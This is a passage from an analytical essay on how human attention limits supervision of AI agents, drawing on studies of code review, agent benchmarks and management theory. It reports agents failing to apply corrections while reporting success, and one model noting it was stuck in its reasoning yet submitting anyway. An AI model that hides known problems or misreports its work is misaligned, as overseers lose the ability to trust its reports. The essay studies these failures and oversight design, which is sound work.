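Both models clearly used the messages but still failed about half of the tasks or more. Some of these tasks may have been too hard. Zou and colleagues didn't report how often the agents succeeded when they had the right request from the start, so the table can't show how many failures the change of mind caused.

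Opus succeeded 47% of the time when a missing detail arrived 20% of the way through the task, and 57% of the time when it arrived 80% of the way through. Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42% over the same change in timing. Late correction therefore did Opus no visible harm, unlike late information about the goal in Gulati and colleagues' experiment. Mistakes in the web tasks may have been easier to repair, since an agent can often go back to a form and change one field.

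Failing to make a requested change is particularly bad for guess-and-correct. In one case, the user had asked for the difference between walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent failed to replace the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the old route. An agent that made the same mistake with the sales report might say the report now uses New York time but leave the totals unchanged. A manager who can't rely on corrections has to check the second version as carefully as the first.

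The test also makes correcting finished work look easier than it is, because it always provides the right message, while a real user has to notice the mistake first.

### What happens to review when output doubles

If people spend less attention on instructions and more on finished work, the work should pile up at review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where this seems to have happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

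| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without writing anything.

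These figures are what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and the extra work bypassed them. The waiting times also fit this explanation. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026. The company got faster overall mainly by sending fewer changes through review with written comments.

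Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers opened more bug fixes, but also about as many more new features, so they don't seem to have been busy repairing the AI-written code. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their measures miss failures in use and code that is hard to maintain, and developers may not think to reverse a change that nobody examined closely.

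The study's design is much stronger on output than on attention. To estimate AI's effect on output, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month. They found an increase of about 46%, less than the raw doubling, but developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, which may bias the estimate. For review, the researchers had only the history of one company. Its managers may have cut back human review because they were short of reviewers, or because they thought the automated reviews were good enough. The researchers didn't measure how long reviewers spent reading, and someone who approves without comment may still have read carefully. The data also don't separate programming mistakes from missing requirements.

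#### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

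Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with effort such as review, coordination and design. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that a lot more code makes up for very little missing human effort. In their model, even unlimited code would then raise the next stage's output by a factor of at most

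(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

if human effort stayed the same. Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which that output rises when there is 1% more code. If θ is 0.5, the most that unlimited code can add is 26%.

The model shows how a human bottleneck could produce the pattern, but it doesn't prove that one did. Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from the shrinking gains and didn't observe how developers spent their time. A release with twice as many new features still counts as one release, so some of the gain may be hidden inside larger releases. People also leave software unreleased for reasons other than a lack of attention, such as nobody needing it. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use in their first three months did not. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users were slow to find them.

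### Tests and AI reviewers

Software could take over much of the checking. The OpenAI team found that its limit had become people's time for testing the product, so it enabled Codex to run the program, reproduce a bug and record videos of the failure and the fix. Agents now do almost all code review. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. They have since written their standards as rules that agents enforce, and they can approve most of the resulting clean-ups in under a minute. People still turn user feedback into success criteria and judge whether the outcome meets them.

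This division of labour makes sense because a test can check a requirement only after somebody has stated it. Until the manager names a time zone, a test written by the agent would probably check for the agent's own guess.

AI reviewers are more flexible than tests, and studies of scientific reviewing suggest that they notice many real problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference. More than half found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the AI missed points that a human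 would probably have caught.

Scientific papers are a favourable case because reviewers can judge them by standards that a whole field shares. A reviewer can't use such standards to work out which time zone a manager had in mind. An AI reviewer could still list the choices that the instructions didn't settle at the top of its report. This would move the task from the second row of the first table to the third, and the manager would need half a minute instead of ten minutes.

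Several agents could also do the task separately and compare results. If two produce different totals for Monday, someone should look into why. But the overlap between AI reviewers suggests that agents may often all make the same default choice, and then their agreement is only weak evidence of what the manager wanted.

### What is left of the fourth premise

The fourth premise is that neither reviewing the work afterwards nor organising it better removes the demand for attention. This is true of review, but weaker than it sounds. The agent doesn't need to ask about many gaps in the task if it states its guesses clearly and the manager can correct them in a minute. The premise holds firmly only where a mistake would stay hidden, where correcting it would mean rereading a long piece of work, or where the agent is about to do something it can't undo.

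The bottleneck argument also requires the remaining demand for attention to be large enough to hold agents back. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled while the median reviewer wrote no more comments than before. Scarce attention didn't stop the code from being merged, but it may have reduced the share that anyone examined closely. Whether attention limited useful autonomy there depends on the quality of the unexamined code, which merge and revert rates don't measure.

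## Management by exception

A manager who reviews every finished report spends most of that time on reports with nothing wrong with them. Looking only at the cases an agent flags as unusual would take less attention. The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor called this the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1903).

Taylor describes the manager of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" with letters and reports, who thinks he has to initial every one to stay in touch with it. Under the exception principle, he would receive only short summaries that compare results with past averages or with set standards. An assistant would first go over these summaries and mark the exceptions, both good and bad. The manager could then see in a few minutes how things were going, and spend his time on policy and on judging the people under him.

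Under management by exception, routine work goes ahead without the manager, who sees only departures from what was expected. An AI agent managed this way works alone and escalates whatever it can't or shouldn't settle itself. Requiring the manager to approve every action is the opposite, since it overloads them with routine work. Random inspection differs from both, because the manager checks a sample of the work whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

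Management by exception works only if four conditions hold:

- The agent recognises an exception when it meets one.
- The threshold is sensible, so the manager hears about the time zone but not about the font.
- The person who receives the exception has enough context to decide.
- Silence reliably means that all is well.

In Taylor's version, someone other than the worker looked for exceptions and had averages or standards to compare the results with. Agents often lack these protections, because an agent usually judges its own work and a new kind of task has no past average.

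### An expired password and a wrong time zone

Management by exception works very well when, for example, the password for the orders database has expired. The agent gets an error when it tries to log in and can't fetch any orders, so it asks the manager for access. The manager can grant it in a minute without recalling what the report was for.

Now suppose the password works and the agent groups the orders by day in Los Angeles time, although the manager wants New York time. The agent checks that the daily totals add up to the total for all orders, and they do. The work meets the goal as the agent understands it, so the agent reports success. The manager receives the same message as if the time zone had been right.

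Even Taylor's assistant might miss this mistake. Moving three hours of orders from one day to another changes the daily totals somewhat but hardly affects the weekly totals, so the figures could stay close to their past averages.

Agents can also fail to report problems outside their instructions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model with a narrow task may omit a hazard it would otherwise report. An agent told to add up sales might likewise fail to mention 200 identical orders from one address.

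### How much silence tells the manager

The value of an agent's silence depends on the work as well as on the agent. Let g be the share of tasks with a gap that the agent would fill wrongly, and r the share of those gaps that it notices and asks about. If it asks about nothing else and always gets a good answer, then

share of silent runs that are wrong = g × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − g × r)

The table uses invented numbers.

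| Kind of work | g | r | Silent runs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Routine | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| New | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| New | 30% | 90% | 4% |

An agent that notices 60% of the gaps is safe enough to leave alone on routine work, but about one in seven of its silent runs on new work is wrong. Even an agent that notices 90% of the gaps makes more silent errors on new work than the 60% agent makes on routine work. Taylor introduces the exception principle right after complaining about the losses from failing to standardise "all small details". Standardising those details would keep g low.

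### Testing whether agents know when to ask

Researchers can measure how many gaps an agent notices by planting some. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks. Half are repairs to real programs, and half are questions to answer from a database. Annotators built three to five "blockers" into each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a gap that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without defining "quick". Missing information makes up 42% of the blockers, ambiguous requests 36% and contradictions 22%.

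The agents could send questions to a simulated person, played by an AI model. The model compared each question with the list of blockers and gave the answer if the question concerned one of them. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models almost never passed without asking.

They scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

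Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. An agent that resolved four of five blockers by asking 50 questions would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and its Ask-F1 would be 14.5%.

The table shows the results for models from early 2026. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

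| Model and kind of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programs | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
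| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programs | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, programs | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programs | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |

The pass rates fell so far partly because an agent fails if it misses even one blocker. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only 14% of the time. Recall better indicates how often these agents recognised an exception, and it was below two-thirds in every case.

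Many of the blockers became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them on the database tasks, but only 11% when it had the task description but no access to the database. This supports the claim in the bottleneck argument that nobody can ask every question at the start.

An AI judge also sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in 45% of its failures that the judge attributed to poor alignment with the task. A manager may therefore hear nothing from an agent even when it has recognised an exception.

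#### Scores have risen quickly

These results are already out of date. An earlier version of Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had Claude Opus 4.7 first, with a combined pass rate of 28%. In the newest version, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 80%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 67% and GPT-6 Astra with 65%.

Training can evidently improve recognition. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for each question about a blocker and a penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model then resolved more blockers and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programs, and vice versa. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing rather than assuming.

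A high HiL-Bench score doesn't show that a manager can safely rely on an agent's silence in ordinary work, though. Every task in the benchmark contains blockers, so an agent can do well by always assuming that something is missing. The same habit would interrupt the manager unnecessarily when a request has no important gaps. The instructions also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and when to ask that person. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could train on them.

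Instructions alone can change how often an agent asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested complete products on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. Adding detailed guidance on asking and an extra tool for asking raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. Codex responded most to a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. That rule suits a test where the records never contain the answer, but it would make the sales agent ask about cancelled orders even when last year's report explains them.

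### What developers look at

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Before the work began, the developers set limits and wrote standing instructions. They planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This way of working is already close to management by exception, and it fits the tendency of experienced Claude Code users to interrupt more and approve less.

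Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code themselves. One of them spent quite a while on a change as small as a font size. Many therefore used shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

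Each shortcut is an informal way to spot exceptions, but none would catch the wrong time zone. The plan includes the step "group orders by day", the tests pass, and the table of totals looks normal. A manager who doesn't know how databases store times would probably trust the agent on that too.

One developer instead read and approved every line of serious code, because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how it worked. Others checked prototypes lightly and important systems closely, which is a sensible way to set the threshold. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

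Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The study can't show how people supervise an agent that runs overnight.

### Losing practice and context

An agent may correctly report an exception to someone who can no longer deal with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants where a computer handles routine control and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may now be inexperienced. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

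Supervisors also lose context. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act quickly after an alarm must decide with very little information. A manager who gets one question from an agent after six hours of silence is in a similar position, unless the question includes the context.

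*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects some evidence that such losses occur. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the fall. Some regulators require regular practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter.

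Gan and Gan also use a model to show that an organisation can lose this ability without being careless. In their example, replacing a weak automatic checker with a strong one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. The organisation then has less reason to pay for human practice, so it stops. When the strong checker first fails, people detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at an organisation with the weak one. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the incentive is plausible.

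Loss of skill matters less for missing requirements than it does in a power plant. The manager won't forget which office's day they care about just because an agent writes the report. But someone who no longer works with the orders may become too unfamiliar with them to notice a strange Monday total.

Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is out of control. She concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If an agent picks a time zone without telling the user, a wrong choice would be hard to notice.

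### Supervising agents like employees

Organisations have always had to delegate work to people who might misunderstand it or pursue their own goals. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that organisations' methods for managing this risk will mostly work for agents too. When he tried Claude Code, he found step-by-step approval ineffective because he often didn't understand the proposed action, and he soon gave the agent blanket permission for many commands.

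Lee prefers to limit what an agent can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, a worker gets only the keys and files that the job requires. This is easier with agents than with employees, since a company can make a separate copy for each task and confine it to a sandbox, a closed environment containing only the necessary data. Nobody has to watch every action. If the result is bad, the user deletes the copy and tries again. Before a full release, the work goes through the checks that software companies already use for human programmers: automated tests, review by an experienced developer, a release to perhaps 1% of users, and a way to undo the change.

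This is a strong argument about harmful actions. Management by exception doesn't have to rely on the agent to report everything dangerous, because the sandbox makes many dangerous actions impossible. This also lets a firm do less review for a video game than for a hospital.

The argument is weaker when an agent misreads the goal. It can use the wrong time zone without leaving its sandbox, and deleting the copy helps only after someone notices the mistake. Lee expects programmers to use the time they save to review code, so his approach still depends on their attention. In a study of one company by He and colleagues, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output grew.

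A gradual release is more promising, because it can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to look for. The manager could send the sales report to one colleague in the New York office before everyone else. That colleague knows what Monday's advertising was supposed to achieve and may notice that the sales don't match. This uses the colleague's attention, but they were going to read the report anyway.

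### Finding misreadings that nobody reported

Since an agent can't report a misreading it hasn't noticed, some checks have to happen even when it reports no problem. The check that takes the least effort is a short written statement of assumptions. If the agent lists only the choices it remembers making, however, it may leave out the time zone. A fixed form works better. For every sales report, it could require the time zone, the currency, the treatment of cancelled orders and the intended readers. The agent then has to state a time zone even if it never noticed there was a choice. But somebody has to anticipate which details matter, which is easier for the tenth sales report than for the first.

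Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest questions for the person as well, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the person can judge related actions together.

A milestone is a planned point when the person checks the work whether or not the agent has a question. For the sales report, the person could check the total for one day before the agent builds the rest. Like the sample questions for the customer survey, milestones let the person catch a misreading early, but they take attention even when nothing is wrong. They make most sense for long tasks of a new kind, where the agent's silence is the least reliable sign that the work is on track.

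Random checks can show a manager how far to trust an agent's silence, and so how often to inspect its work, but they can't replace other checks on work that matters. Suppose 15 of 100 silent runs are wrong and the manager inspects ten at random. If inspection always reveals the mistake, the manager has an 82% chance of finding at least one wrong run, but will miss an average of 13.5 of the 15.

Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known mistakes into an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. Missed mistakes would suggest that a reviewer needs a break or more training. Bainbridge doubted a similar idea, because operators who see more artificial failures will stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers about the practice, and always revealing the planted mistakes afterwards, might reduce this problem.

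Some of the attention these checks require can save attention later. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that agents draft lessons from past incidents, and that people review only those that are contested, cross a boundary of authority or could have serious consequences. Later agents can reuse an approved lesson within its scope. Once the manager has caught the wrong time zone, "sales days end at midnight in New York" can become a standard for every sales report, and an agent can recognise a departure from it.

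## Knowledge hierarchies

Under management by exception, the number of workers one manager can support depends on how often they need help and how long the help takes. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modelled this as a knowledge hierarchy, an organisation in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to more knowledgeable people. He and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg later extended the model to people who differ in how much they know. Economists now use it to study AI, with agents as the workers, the managers or both.

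### The span of control

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a simple two-layer version. Each worker takes on one problem per period, say a day. Nobody knows beforehand how difficult a problem is, and a worker solves it if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Otherwise the worker asks the manager. Each referral takes a share h of the manager's day, even if the manager can't solve the problem either.

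If n workers each pass up a share p of their problems, the manager receives n × p referrals a day, and these take up n × p × h of the day. The day is full when this product equals 1. The span of control, meaning the number of workers that one manager can support, is therefore

n = 1 ÷ (h × p)

Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and workers refer 20% of their problems to a manager, who spends a tenth of a day on each referral. The manager can then support 50 workers, who send ten referrals a day. If the workers learn more and refer only 10% of their problems, the manager can support 100. But the problems they still refer are probably the hardest ones. If these take twice as long, the manager can again support only 50.

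This is almost the fan-out formula, since a worker who passes up one problem in five gets through five problems between referrals.

The hierarchy makes good use of scarce expertise. Suppose the workers can solve 80% of problems and the manager 95%. Working alone, the manager would solve 0.95 problems a day on average. At the top of a hierarchy of 50 workers, the manager solves 7.5 problems a day that the workers couldn't.

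The formula also works with agents at the bottom and a person at the top, but counting tasks is then better than counting agents, because an agent may finish in 20 minutes what takes a person a day. With the first set of numbers, one day of the manager's attention supports 50 tasks, whether 50 agents do one each or five agents do ten each.

### Who gains from AI in a hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to an economy of such hierarchies. All the agents run the same AI system, so they have the same knowledge. Computing power is so plentiful that human time limits how much people and agents can do together. Autonomous AI can take on problems itself and advise others, while non-autonomous AI can only advise.

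Autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can leave routine work to many agents and spend their own time on the problems the agents can't solve. The least knowledgeable people have to compete with the agents for routine work, and the best managers switch from helping them to helping agents. The least knowledgeable lose if the AI knows little, but they gain if it knows enough to give them good advice cheaply. People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, because an agent can replace them perfectly.

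Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable people earn less than they would with autonomous AI, and total output is also lower because some computing power stays idle.

Ide and Talamàs cite evidence that fits both cases. In a study of customer support, AI advice made less skilled staff more productive and hardly affected experienced ones. After ChatGPT appeared, job advertisements for entry-level office work fell while those for executives rose. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused these changes, and ChatGPT had little autonomy in 2022.

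For the bottleneck argument, the most relevant case is an expert who helps autonomous agents. In the model, the expert earns the output they add:

value added = n × (share the expert can solve − share the agents can solve)

An expert who can solve 95% of problems, with a span of 50 agents that can solve 80%, adds 7.5 solved problems a day. If the agents improve to 90%, the span doubles to 100, but the value added falls to 5 because the expert now solves only half of the problems that reach them, down from three-quarters. An expert who can support more agents than before may therefore contribute less.

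#### When agents make mistakes

An agent in this model either solves a problem or passes it up the hierarchy, and never gives a wrong answer. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead models AI that makes convincing mistakes, which people can catch only in subjects they know. In all four ways of using AI that the paper considers, the number of human workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. When AI takes over routine work, for example, a firm at first needs fewer workers but about as many experts. It also hires more skilled workers to check the AI's output, and these workers pass fewer problems up to experts as the AI matures.

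Checking also changes the span when agents report directly to a person. If the manager spends a share c of the day checking each task, the formula becomes

n = 1 ÷ (h × p + c)

Suppose c is 0.01, or about five minutes of an eight-hour day. With the original numbers, the span falls from 50 to 33. Halving the referrals raises it back to 50, but even if the agents never asked anything, it would reach only 100. To support more than 100 agents, the manager would have to check faster or check less.

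### When people and AI know different things

In the hierarchies described so far, the manager can solve every problem the workers can, and some others. But people and AI can usually each solve some problems that the other can't. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) therefore gives knowledge two dimensions, with AI stronger in one and people stronger in the other. Solving a problem requires enough knowledge in both.

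An agent tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person. A referral now takes the person as long as a new problem would, so the hierarchy can't gain by saving time on each referral. Computing power is again abundant, so the number of hierarchies depends on how much human time is available. Each person supports 1 ÷ p agents.

If the person and the AI can't combine their knowledge, the value of a day of the person's time is the share of the AI's unsolved problems that the person can solve. Improving the AI where people are stronger has two opposite effects on this share. It lowers the share when the AI takes over problems that the person would have solved, and raises it when the AI takes over problems on which the person would have spent a day and failed.

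Ide and Talamàs prove with an example that either effect can be larger. The table shows what happens to 1,000 problems for one size of improvement.

| | Before | After, if human time gains value | After, if it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves alone | 400 | 706 | 694 |
| Passed up, and the person solves | 200 | 106 | 94 |
| Passed up, and nobody solves | 400 | 188 | 212 |
| Share of referrals the person solves | 33% | 36% | 31% |

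In the middle column, the number of problems that need a person falls by almost half, but an hour of the person's time becomes more valuable. Researchers often measure the gap between how well AI does alone and how well it does with a person. Ide and Talamàs conclude that the value of human time in this model is that gap divided by the number of problems on which the AI fails. The gap alone shrinks from 200 problems to 106 here, which could look like evidence that human input matters less.

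The result changes if the person and the AI can combine what they know to solve problems that neither could solve alone. If they can always do this, every problem the improved AI takes over is one that a person previously helped to solve, so improving the AI where people are stronger always makes human time less valuable.

The sales report shows both possibilities. Suppose a database query keeps timing out and the agent asks the manager, who knows nothing about databases. The question takes up the manager's attention without solving the problem. A better agent would fix the query itself, so the manager could answer a larger share of the questions that reached them. But suppose instead that the agent charts the sales and the manager sees from the chart that Saturdays need a different comparison, which neither would have worked out alone. If a better agent learned to suggest that comparison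 itself, it would replace some of the manager's useful input.

### Knowledge and authority over goals

Parts of the theory fit underspecified tasks well. In these models, knowledge is tacit, so experts can't write down in advance what to do, and nobody can tell who should handle a problem until someone has tried to solve it. This resembles the second premise of the bottleneck argument, that agents need information from people at moments nobody knows in advance.

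The model with one kind of knowledge fits badly, however, because in it nobody helps an AI that knows more than they do. A shop manager who can't write a database query would sit at the bottom of the hierarchy and ask the AI for help. In practice, the manager asks the AI for a report and the AI asks what the report is for, so each depends on the other.

*The Turing Valley* allows for this if one dimension is knowledge of databases and the other is knowledge of what the manager wants. But it still treats each problem as well defined from the start, with a solution that is right or wrong no matter who asked for it, whereas New York time is right for the sales report only because of what this manager wants to do with the report. Ide and Talamàs state that their earlier model does not explain where the work comes from. In that model, somebody has already decided what is worth doing.

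The people in *The Turing Valley* are also interchangeable. A firm that needs another database expert can hire one, but it can't hire a second person who knows what the manager has in mind. It can, however, give someone else authority over the goal. A deputy who is allowed to decide how to define a sales day doesn't have to guess what the manager would have said. This uses the deputy's attention instead of the manager's, and the manager has to accept decisions they might not have made.

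Even an agent that predicts every preference correctly may lack the authority to act on its predictions. It may be sure that the sales team wants to see customers' names, but someone responsible for the data has to allow this.

A more knowledgeable agent therefore asks fewer questions about how to do the work, but it may ask just as many about the goal. The table shows the effect of splitting the referrals in the span formula into these two kinds, assuming that agents refer 20% of their tasks to the manager and that each referral takes a tenth of the manager's day.

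| Passed up because of the work | Passed up because of the goal | Span now | Span if agents knew everything about the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2% | 50 | 500 |
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 100 |
| 2% | 18% | 50 | 56 |

In the first row, the agents' lack of knowledge limits the manager's span, and better models could raise it tenfold. In the last row, even perfect knowledge of databases would barely raise it.

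Anthropic's data on why Claude Code stops give a rough idea of where coding agents belong in a knowledge hierarchy. Between 13% and 48% of stops seemed to concern what the user wanted. If every stop took the same amount of attention and all the other stops disappeared, one person could support between two and eight times as many tasks. That estimate leaves out the time spent checking results, which probably matters more, and the gaps in the instructions that Claude missed. An agent with more knowledge of databases may ask more questions about the goal. For example, it may ask which time zone to use when totalling sales, where a weaker agent would add them up without asking.

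### Agents that answer other agents' questions

A firm could also put a layer of agents between the working agents and the manager. If the working agents pass 20% of their tasks up and the middle agents settle 80% of those, only 4% of the tasks reach the manager, and the manager's span rises from 50 to 250.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm would add a middle layer of agents between the working agents and the manager. The model's agents all have the same knowledge, so an agent in the middle can't solve any problem that the agent below it can't. A middle layer helps only if it has something the working agents lack, such as a larger model that would be too expensive to run on every task, or access to more records, including every answer the manager has given before.

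A middle agent can save the manager's attention even when it can't answer a question itself. If 12 agents need to know when a sales day ends, it can ask the manager once and pass the answer to all of them. It can put urgent questions first, as Wang and colleagues' policy does. It can also include the two candidate totals for Monday, so the manager understands the question faster. In the span formula, merging questions reduces p and explaining them better reduces h.

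#### Agents that organise themselves

People may not have to design such a layer. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing in October 2026 that agents now largely organise themselves. He said he had been wrong to expect that people would need to work out carefully how to organise groups of agents, as they do when building a company. When he described three teams to Codex in a few sentences, it set up 13 agents.

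His main example is the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. A person reading five messages a minute without a break would have read only about one in a hundred. OpenAI assigned groups of agents to different problems, moved more agents to Navier–Stokes as they made progress, and had Codex pass the best ideas between groups, but the agents organised the rest themselves.

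This is strong evidence that a group of agents can do an enormous amount of work with very little human attention, but much weaker evidence that they can do so on underspecified tasks. Nobody knew how to solve the problem, but mathematicians had stated precisely what a solution would have to prove, so the agents didn't need to use any of the 2.7 million messages to ask what OpenAI wanted. Mollick notes that the company set the goals, and he doesn't know how well such groups handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organisation's time.

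*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) is less positive about how well agents work together. It cites research in which doubling the number of agents raised output by only about 40% to 60%, though this doesn't count the benefit of finishing sooner. It also cites studies in which groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost context when they handed work over, or didn't check results properly. Some of these studies date from 2025, so newer agents may do better. But the paper also cites a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and gave most of the credit to individual agents that can work on a problem for a long time.

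Imas and colleagues built a model that separates competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, or skill at working with others. Greater competence lets a firm of a given size produce more, but only better coordination raises the size at which it works best. In their numerical example,

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1

A firm of specialists who each score 0.75 on coordination works best with six members. Adding one coordinator who scores 0.97 raises the average enough to support a firm of seven. The coordinator is poor at every task and would earn 0.70 alone, but earns 2.41 in the firm.

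When AI in this example does the tasks better than everyone but still coordinates only about as well as an average person, human coordinators earn more than human specialists, though both earn less than before. When AI becomes good enough at coordination, some coordinators lose their jobs. Imas and colleagues emphasise that these are scenarios, not forecasts.

If this is right, a person who keeps agents from getting in each other's way has a valuable job now but may not keep it. Many engineers who complain about managing five sessions at once are partly doing this work. The model leaves out who decides what the firm should make and which questions go to whom, so it can't show whether better coordination would also reduce questions about goals.

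#### The questions that still reach the person

The four gaps in the sales report show what a middle layer can do:

| Question | Can a middle agent settle it? |
|---|---|
| Do cancelled orders count as sales? | Yes, from the note in last year's report |
| Which time zone defines a day? | Only after the manager has answered it once |
| Should each day be compared with the same day a week earlier? | No, because the manager has no view until they see the totals |
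| May the sales team see customers' names? | Only if whoever is responsible for the data has already made a rule |

The person therefore still gets questions about preferences they haven't expressed or formed, decisions that nobody has authorised an agent to make, and conflicts between goals. For example, if the finance department wants days to end on New York time and the Los Angeles office wants them to end on Los Angeles time, a middle agent can explain the disagreement but has no authority to settle it.

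A middle agent may also answer questions that it should have passed to the manager. Suppose it settles 40 of the 50 questions that come from 250 tasks, and 10% of its answers are wrong. The manager spends a full day on the other ten questions and never hears about the four mistakes. If the same wrong answer goes to every agent that asks, it can spoil many reports at once. A mistaken rule about time zones, for example, would make the reports agree with each other, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake. The middle layer could record its answers about goals in one short list, which the manager could check without reading every report.

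### How much better organisation can remove

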